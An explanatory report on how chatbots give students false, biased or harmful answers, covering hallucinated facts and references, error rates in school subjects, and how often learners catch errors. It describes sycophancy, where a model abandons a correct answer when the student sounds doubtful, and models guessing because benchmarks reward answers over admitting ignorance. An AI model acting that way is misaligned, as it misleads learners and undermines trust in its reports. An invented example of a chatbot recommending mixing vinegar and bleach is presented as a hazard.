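# Errors, bias and harmful content in AI answers used by students, and why learners find them hard to spot

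## What can be wrong with an AI answer that a student receives?

School and university students now ask many of their questions to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that reply to typed questions in ordinary language. Students ask them to explain osmosis, show the steps for solving an equation, comment on an essay, or give advice about a course or a friend. Many of the replies help, but some contain false statements, some vary with who is asking or lean towards one culture's view, and a few could hurt a student who acted on them.

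Students usually read a chatbot's answer alone. In ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the Harvard researcher Beck Tench points out that students now ask chatbots questions they used to ask teachers. A teacher who never hears the question can't correct the answer, so the student has to find anything wrong with it.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. During training, developers run huge amounts of writing through the program and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to the words that actually follow. When a student types a question, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

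In an example from Duke University Libraries, a model reliably names Lima as the capital of Peru because its training text states this often and consistently. Where the training text is sparse or contradictory, several continuations are plausible, and the model may produce a false one in a sentence that reads just as smoothly. Developers also train their models on people's ratings of answers, and many chatbots now search the web or work through intermediate steps before replying. Errors still occur, and many Duke students have encountered them.

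A general chatbot will attempt almost any request, including one for finished homework. An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo, is a chatbot set up to teach, usually by giving hints and feedback. Such tools also offer guiding questions and prompts about strategy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. To make a tutor, a company typically adds instructions, course materials and filters to a model, which may be the same one that runs a general chatbot. A tutor can therefore still give a false hint or mark a correct step as wrong. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) found that 68% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general tools, and 14% use tutors.

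### False, biased and harmful answers

A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as true, such as a wrong date or a reference to a book that does not exist.

*Demographic bias* is a systematic difference in answers linked to a student's gender, race, language, income or similar trait. One odd reply does not prove demographic bias, because a chatbot can answer the same question from the same person in different ways. *Cultural bias* is a systematic tilt toward the facts, examples, values or language of some cultures over others. A chatbot whose examples of great novels nearly all come from Britain and the United States has this bias, even if every novel it lists is great.

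*Harmful output* is an answer that could injure the student or others, or that is unsuitable for the student's age. Errors, bias and harmful output overlap. For example, an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is both false and harmful.

An answer can be wrong about the world or wrong about the material that the student supplied. For example, if a student asks for the solution of 2x + 3 = 11 and the chatbot solves 2x − 3 = 11 instead, its result, x = 7, is correct for the equation it solved, but the student's equation gives x = 4. Similarly, a student might paste in a passage arguing that railways ruined the canal towns and get a summary that says railways made those towns rich. A historian might defend that claim, but it is not in the passage.

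An answer can also match its source and still be wrong about the world. If an old textbook lists Pluto as the ninth planet, a summary that repeats this is faithful to the textbook but out of date. The two kinds of error need different checks. A student can catch a misread equation or a distorted summary by going back to the worksheet or passage, without outside knowledge. This depends on having read the original, which a student who asked for a summary may not have done. To catch an error about the world, the student needs to know the subject or consult another source.

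### An invented homework exchange

In this invented example, fourteen-year-old Leila has a worksheet on acids and bases. She tells a general-purpose chatbot that she is a girl in ninth grade who likes chemistry. She asks how the pH scale works, what experiment she could do in the kitchen, and which jobs chemistry might lead to.

The reply is friendly and mostly right. It explains that a lower pH means a stronger acid and that 7 is neutral, but wrongly adds that a drink with a pH of 3 is twice as acidic as one with a pH of 6. It also suggests a dangerous experiment, which is to pour vinegar into household bleach and watch what happens. For jobs, it lists nursing, cosmetics and primary teaching. When boys send the same message with only the word "girl" changed, the AI repeatedly suggests chemical engineering and drug research.

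The sentence about the drinks is false. Each step down the pH scale means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions, so the drink at pH 3 has 10 × 10 × 10, or a thousand, times the concentration of the drink at pH 6. To notice the error, Leila would have to know that the scale works by multiplication, which is roughly what the worksheet was meant to teach her. The error also looks like sound arithmetic, because 6 is twice 3.

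Nothing in the list of jobs is false, since people who like chemistry do become nurses. Leila could know chemistry thoroughly and still see nothing wrong with the list. She would need to compare her answer with one given to a boy, and she would need many such pairs to rule out chance.

Mixing vinegar and bleach releases chlorine, a poisonous gas. An ordinary fact-check could mislead Leila, because the mixture does react as described. She needs a sense of danger, or the habit of reading the bottle's label before she pours. With violent or sexual material, she needs a sense of what is suitable for her age. Some children do report noticing unsuitable content. In Common Sense Media's survey *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 17% of American chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said that a chatbot had shown them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of these children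 told a trusted adult.

### Relying on an answer too much or too little

Students need to trust correct answers as well as notice errors. A student who distrusted every answer would never be misled, but would also gain nothing from the correct ones. Researchers therefore look at both whether the answer was right and what the student did with it.

| | Student accepts the answer | Student rejects the answer |
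|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that a learner rejects or reports, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that a learner rejects.

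A made-up example shows why both the detection rate and the false alarm rate are necessary. Say a student receives twenty answers, of which five are wrong, and rejects two of the wrong ones and three of the right ones. The detection rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and the false alarm rate is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The student has handled fourteen of the twenty answers properly. A classmate who accepts everything without reading it handles fifteen properly, but has a detection rate of zero. As chatbots become more accurate, blind acceptance scores better on a simple count of properly handled answers, so that count becomes a worse measure of judgement.

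The table records accepting an answer as a yes or no, but students can accept part of one, for example by keeping the method and redoing the sum. The table also fits false statements much better than bias. Leila's list of jobs is neither right nor wrong in the table's sense, and she could accept every line and still be worse off than the boys.

### What students say about their own use

All the survey figures below are self-reports: students describing their habits to a pollster, with nobody checking the description against what they typed.

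*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. Of these, 95% used AI in some way and 94% had used it to prepare assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The most common use for assessed work was getting a concept explained (61%), followed by summarising an article (49%) and finding ideas for research (40%). Twelve per cent had put AI text directly into assessed work.

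The figures for schools are lower, and they depend a good deal on who asks and how. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. Some 48% had used chatbots to research a topic, 43% for maths problems and 35% to edit their own writing. Pew's 2024 figure, cited in The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), was 26%, but that question covered only ChatGPT. By spring 2026, according to Common Sense Media, 70% of the same age group were using AI tools, a wider category than chatbots, for schoolwork.

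The share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). The figures come from *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), which drew on a youth panel run by the research organisation RAND.

The broadest data on students' chatbot use come from PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which had more than 760,000 participants across 91 countries and economies. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Only 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

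Trust is harder to measure from such surveys. Stephenson and Armstrong asked what makes students less likely to use AI for their studies. False results put off 35%, down from 51% a year earlier, and biased results put off 32%, down from 37%. The chatbots may have improved, or students may have got used to the errors; the percentages don't show which. Satisfaction is high, however. In the Pew survey, 51% of all teenagers said that chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful with their schoolwork, and only 3% said they had been of little or no help.

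Younger users may also misjudge what AI can do. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, only 35% correctly marked as false the statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. The item is a little unfair, since a chatbot will often flag a false claim when asked about it. Still, a child who believes the statement has little reason to check a chatbot's answers.

In 2024, 49% of American teenagers said that they verify AI information with other sources, according to a summary of Common Sense Media research in Another Think Coming's *Dawn of AI Era Report* (2024). Common Sense Media's 2026 schoolwork survey measured checking less directly, by asking what teenagers do with an AI answer and letting them pick several options. Of those who use AI for schoolwork, 35% fix or improve the answer from what they know, 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves, and 25% use it as it stands.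 Rewriting for style doesn't correct errors. And 43% use AI to check whether their own finished answer is correct, but the chatbot's assessment may itself go unchecked.

Students can check AI answers against other sources, and most British undergraduates still use such sources. But 8% told Stephenson and Armstrong that they mostly use generative AI and rarely turn to webpages, textbooks or lecture notes, which leaves them with little to check the answers against.

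The same tension between doubt and use exists outside formal education. In *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025) surveyed 776 adults in Germany in February 2025 about learning in daily life, including hobbies, practical skills, work and, for nearly half of the learners, university study. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The sample was young and comfortable with technology, so the finding that 88% learn with LLMs probably overstates the share in the general population.

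When these 678 learners were asked to tick the challenges they face, 68% chose misinformation and 29% chose bias. Yet 63% use LLMs for factual questions. At least 211 learners (31%) must be in both groups, since 460 ticked misinformation and 429 ask factual questions. Terzimehić and colleagues call this a contradiction, but it need not be one, because a person can ask a factual question and then look the answer up. Most respondents agreed that the output requires fact-checking, though the survey cannot show how many actually do it.

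It also cannot show how often the answers were wrong. People can report only the errors they noticed or suspected, so the 68% leaves out any that learners missed. The much lower figure for bias has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because 89% of these learners mainly use LLMs alone, and someone who sees only the answers they receive has nothing to compare them with.

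## Why are fluent answers sometimes false, and how often in schoolwork?

Most students who use chatbots regularly have noticed one make an error. Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) report in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* that 84% of respondents had received incorrect or confusing answers. Surveys of students like this one can't measure how often chatbots are wrong. To measure that, researchers have to ask a model questions whose answers they already know. The error rates they find range from about 2% to well over half, depending on the model, the task and how they ask the questions. The way errors arise explains much of this variation.

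### How training leads to false statements

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Some false answers repeat false statements from the training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their argument depends on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling because thousands of examples follow the same patterns. But nothing about a person's name or job helps to predict their birthday, so a model can learn the date only if it is in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times. A local doctor's might appear once, in an obituary, and most people's never appear.

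The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a good guide to how much is missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday notices someone reads are about people mentioned in no other notice, then roughly one in five further notices will probably be about somebody new. The reader could only guess those people's birthdays, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear just once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

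The model could avoid these errors by leaving a blank, but pretraining pushes it to imitate its training text, where a date nearly always follows the words "she was born on", so it produces a date. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

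The general argument relates how often a model generates false statements to how well its own probabilities can sort a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Apart from some correction terms, which are often small, the share of the model's generated statements that are false is at least twice its error rate at sorting. If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model sorts dates for it wrongly half the time. Twice 50% is 100%, so the model will almost always generate a wrong date. For Einstein's birthday the sorting error is close to zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect a mistake.

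Models can also make errors when they have the information they need. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word contains one. Models receive text in chunks, in this case something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard for them to identify individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. The extra steps help because the question contains the necessary information, but they can't recover a fact that was never in the training text, such as a person's birthday.

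Hallucination can still be avoided. As the 2025 paper points out, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. But developers could in principle use the later stages of training to teach a model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the way the field scores models discourages developers from doing this.

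### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of a hundred questions, answering them all earns about 20 points and produces about 80 false statements, while saying "I don't know" every time produces no false statements but scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

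They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. The instruction would be to answer only when confidence is above a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence at which answering starts to pay | Average score, 20% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
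|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Even a one-point deduction turns the 20% guess from a small gain into a clear loss. Some school and university entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in the past, the American SAT.

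The arithmetic is sound, but it shows what the scoring rewards, not how much hallucination the scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because access to better sources would help with missing knowledge but would do less about a habit of answering regardless.

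### Invented references

Like birthdays, a paper's co-authors, year and page numbers follow hardly any pattern, and the training text may mention most papers only a few times. But the model has seen the format of references many times, so it can easily produce one with plausible surnames and a plausible journal for a paper that nobody wrote. SDSU Library's *What is an AI hallucination?* reports that students often ask librarians at San Diego State University for books and articles that AI has made up.

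Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed a reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Across all 26 models, 55% of the responses were invented references. Among the five models released in 2026 the figure was 35%, and only 32% of responses were right in every detail. The task was unusual because in 50 of the passages the missing reference was itself fabricated, so there was no original to recover. However, a response naming any real paper would have counted as real, and adjusting for the mix of passages barely changed the results.

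Two Anthropic models in this test illustrate the scoring problem. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable details, and invented references in only 10% of all responses, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered, and was right in every detail 55% of the time, the highest rate. Opus 4.8 was fully right at most 38% of the time, because it declined or invented a reference in the other 62%. A benchmark that counted only correct references would rank Opus 4.8 below Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.8 invented fewer. When Opus 4.8 did answer, it still invented 21% of its references.

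Many of the remaining references were partly true, which makes them hard to check. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. A student who searches for the title will find the paper, conclude that the reference is fine and copy the wrong names into an essay.

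False answers seem to be more common on specialised topics, as the argument about rare facts would predict. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, wrote six literature reviews on mental health. According to PsyPost, 46% of the references in the specialised review of binge eating disorder were invented, compared with 17% in the general overview. With so few reviews, all from an old model, the direction of the difference is more useful than the percentages.

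The rate also depends heavily on the test. *GhostCite* (2026) found 51% of GPT-5's citations invalid. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which tested the ordinary ChatGPT product on orthopaedics questions, 7% of 2,736 references were invented, and fewer than half were entirely correct. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) put the rate for the smaller GPT-5-mini at 11%. The studies differ in subject, prompts and what they count as invalid, so a single "hallucination rate for references" doesn't mean much.

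Models that search the web can still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that search-equipped models gave as sources. For ten models from 2024 and 2025, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, dead links, including those to pages that had once existed, ranged from 4% in mathematics to 17% in medicine. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. Even when a link works, the page may not support the claim.

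More thorough searching can help. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from AI tools of mid-2025 and found that 3% were invented and 64% cited real papers but got some detail wrong. ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which runs many searches before it writes, invented no references and got 78% completely right. But Google's deep research tool had the highest rate of invented web addresses in the tests by Rao and colleagues.

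Restricting a model to supplied sources can prevent fabricated citations. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), GPT-5.2 was told to write well-referenced prose, with no limit on which literature it could cite. It fabricated 34 of 135 citations (25%), in many cases by attaching the wrong authors to a real identifier. When the system allowed only sources from a supplied collection, neither of the two models tested fabricated any of their 168 citations. A student who uploads the course reading list and asks for references from it alone is therefore much less likely to get fabricated ones than a student who asks an open question. Professional writers do not reliably catch fabricated references either. Fortune (2026) reports from another audit by Topaz's team that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first weeks of 2026 had at least one non-existent reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

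### Error rates in physics, statistics and computer science

School and introductory university subjects are generally easier for a model than references, as expected given how often textbooks repeat their content. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on questions from Japan's national school assessment. The models averaged about 85% on multiple-choice mathematics, and the best score on Japanese language was 80%. A test with many repetitions can show how unevenly the errors fall, which averages like these do not.

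Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, ran such a test on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model of late 2025. They took 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test on electricity and magnetism. The model received each question as a screenshot, 100 separate times, with no memory of earlier attempts. It answered 76.25% of the mechanics trials and 57.12% of the electricity trials correctly. (Deutsch and Oca also showed some of its solutions to students.)

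The 76% in mechanics is an average over questions with very different success rates. GPT-5.1 got eleven of the twenty right every time and another three right 98 times out of 100. It never got three others right, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials. It was right about 44% of the time on the remaining three. In electricity, it always got eleven questions right, never got two right, and averaged about 30% on the other thirteen. For a student, then, the reliability of an answer depended far more on the question than on luck.

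These scores probably understate how well the same model would have done for a student in a chat window. Deutsch and Oca restricted the output to a single letter, which left no room for visible working, and the model had to read a diagram from a screenshot before it could do any physics. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 100% on a different set of mechanics and electromagnetism questions with diagrams in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026). The physics benchmark is better evidence of the pattern of errors than of how often a current chatbot gets physics wrong.

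An AI tutor can give wrong feedback even when the teacher has supplied the correct solutions. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked all the feedback GPT-4 gave on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. Seventy first-course students worked through 38 exercises, and the model received the task, the scoring guide, the correct answer and the student's answer. Of 2,389 feedback texts, 167 (7%) contained an error.

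Feedback was faulty in about 11% of cases when the answer was incorrect, compared with under 3% when it was correct. Students who have just got a question wrong most need the explanation and are usually least able to judge it.

Two exercises produced 64 of the 167 errors. In one, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but the model kept using an older table from the same set of exercises. In the other, a regression included a variable coded 1 for households with children and 0 for those without, and the feedback treated it as the number of children. If the coefficient were −150 euros, for example, it would mean that households with children spend 150 euros less than those without, but the feedback would imply that spending falls by 150 euros with each additional child. That explanation is grammatical, uses the right vocabulary and would be correct if the variable were the number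 of children.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish such convincing errors from ones that a student would probably spot. The more obvious errors included mentioning birds and fish in feedback on a question about cat and dog ownership, and rejecting an answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave 30 cents. The convincing errors included confusing ordinal variables, which have an order, with nominal ones, which do not, and giving a formula for the chi-squared statistic next to an explanation of a different method.

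The audit defined error broadly, counting anything that might confuse a beginner. The model, a GPT-4 version from June 2023, was also old by the time the audit appeared, so the 7% figure is probably too high for newer models. But the two most common errors were failures to use the supplied material correctly, and they occurred even though the model had been given the right answers.

Course material does help with questions that depend on it, at least with large models. For *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a university course on visual data analysis, a topic they chose because it is probably rare in training text. Each question had four options, any number of which could be right. On average, GPT-5.2 got 71% of the questions completely right and GPT-4o got 61%. With the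 lecture slides, GPT-5.2's average rose from about 58% to about 85%, presumably in part because the researchers wrote the questions from those same slides.

Two models small enough to run on a university's own computers averaged 26% and 38%, and giving them the slides made them slightly worse. A school that loads course notes into a cheap local tutor could therefore make the tutor's answers worse.

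The scoring also shows how small errors add up. GPT-5.2 judged 91% of the individual options correctly, but a question is completely right only if all four judgements are. 0.91⁴ is about 0.69, close to the observed 71%. A ten-step solution with a 1% chance of error at each step would go wrong about one time in ten.

### Why asking again often fails

A student who doubts an answer can ask again, but whether this helps depends on how the model's probabilities are spread. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and its wrong answers vary, the most common answer from three attempts will be right about 90% of the time, and any disagreement is a useful warning. On the two mechanics questions where GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option 100 times out of 100, asking again would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. Repeated attempts are not independent opinions, because they all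 come from the same model with the same internal numbers.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these *self-consistent errors*. It samples fifteen more answers to each question that a model got wrong, and counts the error as self-consistent if all fifteen mean the same as the original answer. Methods that look for hallucinations by checking whether a model contradicts itself will miss these errors. If a student asks again in the same conversation and sounds doubtful, the model may also drop a correct answer, which is known as sycophancy.

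Asking a second chatbot is a better check, but not an independent one, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models can share its misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong and there were three wrong options, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so substantially more often. More accurate models made more similar errors, so this check may become less useful as chatbots improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 hard science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, and all four got the same six questions wrong, though with so few questions the result is only suggestive. A student who gets different answers from two chatbots knows that at least one is wrong, but matching answers are weaker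 evidence of accuracy than they seem.

### The strongest models of late 2026

Most of the results so far come from models that newer ones have overtaken. The best current evidence on elementary questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as reading a short text in a picture, counting mugs or following a simple rule. The team kept only questions that at least one of a group of models from earlier in the year had answered incorrectly. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

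The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it attempted each of the four variants in a group four times. The top five averaged 86% on that measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries | Right in all sixteen answers to a group |
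|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The middle columns show how much asking again could help. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, three further tries raise the chance of seeing a right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. It makes very few errors, but nearly all of them persist when the question is repeated. Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, is wrong far more often, but many of its errors appear on some tries and not others, so a student who asked twice would often see two different answers and have reason to doubt them. The stronger model is clearly the better choice, but students get less warning when it is wrong.

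In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. This matters for students whose teachers alter textbook problems. Small models sometimes reached the right result step by step, then wrote a different final answer.

Models may well do better on ordinary typed homework than the 96% to 98% they scored here. These questions are not from any curriculum, and the team chose them because models had failed them. Individual people working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, so the best models now beat a typical person even on a test designed to make models fail, whereas a year earlier GPT-5.1 was failing basic mechanics.

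People and models still differ in visual perception. Errors in perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. People found the picture questions easiest and the logic and arithmetic questions harder, whereas the picture questions were the hardest for the models.

Longer reasoning does little to reduce the visual errors, because a model that has misread a picture bases its later steps on the misreading. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistent success rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

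Other recent tests also found that models often misread images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best score on recognising text in images was 45%, and on 62% of the counting questions, none of the eight models first tested answered correctly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53% of failures on its visual puzzles to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. It also found that when five or more models failed the same task, most of them failed for the same reason, so a second chatbot may well misread the picture too. Both benchmarks are deliberately hard, and their tasks are more difficult than reading a clear photo of a printed worksheet.

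### What this means for photographed homework

When a student photographs a problem, the model has to read the page and then solve the problem. The strongest models are now very good at solving school problems, so a larger share of the remaining risk comes from misreading the page. Among the nine best models in Humanity's First Exam, consistent success ranged from 83% to 97% on text-only questions and from 64% to 89% on questions with images.

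An AI can misread a diagram, as it can an equation, and then do all the working correctly. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* describes a typical misreading, in which the AI failed to see that a force on a block on a slope was horizontal, not parallel to the slope. If, for example, the force were 10 newtons and the slope 30 degrees, the force along the slope would be 10 × cos 30°, or about 8.7 newtons. An AI that read the force as parallel would use 10 newtons instead. Its later steps would be consistent with that figure, and its final answer would be wrong by too little to make a student suspicious. In Humanity's First Exam, 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined were also near misses, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

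Real photographs add their own difficulties. Most earlier tests had used clean images, so Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *MathReal* from 2,000 school mathematics questions that people had photographed with handheld devices. They sorted the flaws in the photos into poor image quality, awkward angles and irrelevant content in the frame.

Models also make mistakes with handwriting and drawings. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), blurred photos led the model to leave out or miscopy parts of students' work, and from one rotated page it transcribed a correct answer that the student had not written. A chatbot used to check handwritten homework could therefore mark as correct an answer the student never wrote. *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025) found that the best model judged handwritten arithmetic with 95% accuracy, but every model did considerably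 worse on students' drawings.

The risk is therefore much higher for a geometry diagram, a circuit or a graph than for a printed equation in good light. If the question is only text, typing it avoids most of the risk. Reading a diagram is the step that longer reasoning improves least, so the student can ask the chatbot to list the labels, values and directions it has read before it solves anything, and compare the list with the page.

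## How often do learners notice the errors?

In recent studies, learners caught from about 15% to more than 90% of the errors in the chatbot answers they saw. The lowest figure comes from people who were learning a subject at the time, and the highest from students whose only task was to judge whether a solution was right.

### Learning statistics from a chatbot with planted errors

The experiment closest to ordinary studying is by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics, placed it in an online course like those on Coursera, and scripted it to make specific factual errors about the course topics. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot as much as they liked. They could also use an online textbook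 and web search. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers told participants to report anything wrong they noticed and offered a small bonus for doing so.

Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university.

Some learners may have noticed an error without clicking the button, so 15% could understate the share of errors they noticed. But their practice scores suggest this didn't happen often. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, while a control group whose chatbot made no planted errors got 60% to 66%. Someone who spotted a false statement and looked up the correct one should have scored about as well as the control group. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually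 means the groups were not formed purely by chance, so they may have differed in other ways, but those differences alone would be hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. However, practice scores fell most among people who knew less statistics beforehand and among women, so low reporting rates do not fully explain whose scores fell most. Two learners can miss the same error but have their scores fall by different amounts, for instance if one already half-knows the correct rule and uses it anyway.

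### Judging four physics solutions

Deutsch and Oca got a very different result when they showed GPT-5.1's physics solutions to engineering students at Duke University. Each of the 38 students saw four multiple-choice questions, along with GPT-5.1's answers and short explanations. They said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were. The survey told them not to use AI tools.

| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
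|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 cases, a detection rate of 92%. They also rejected the right ones in 16 of 76 cases, a false alarm rate of 21%. (One passage in the paper has this the other way round and describes students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. The counts show the opposite.)

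Both wrong solutions gave the option GPT-5.1 had chosen in most of its attempts, so asking again would rarely expose the error. Most of these students still caught the errors, presumably from what they knew of physics. Participants had to have studied mechanics or electricity and magnetism, but not necessarily both. Some may have judged the electricity questions without having taken the course, which might explain why nearly a third rejected the correct solution there.

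Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations, but their measure counts correct judgements on all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers. The correlation therefore doesn't show that frequent users missed more errors. It also doesn't fit well with the statistics experiment, in which people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. Deutsch and Oca's study had only 38 volunteers from one university and four questions, so it is too early to say whether experience with AI helps or hinders students in noticing errors.

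Learners' confidence did not indicate whether their judgements were correct either. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, right or wrong, including several of the six in which they accepted a wrong solution.

### What students did during real quizzes

Neither study shows what students do when nobody has mentioned errors. The best evidence on that is a field study by Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), *Do Students Rely on AI?* In autumn 2023, university students in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health spent 30 minutes of their regular group study sessions working with GPT-4 instead of their usual human peers. They could ask it about quiz problems before submitting their own answers. The data cover 315 conversations with 182 students.

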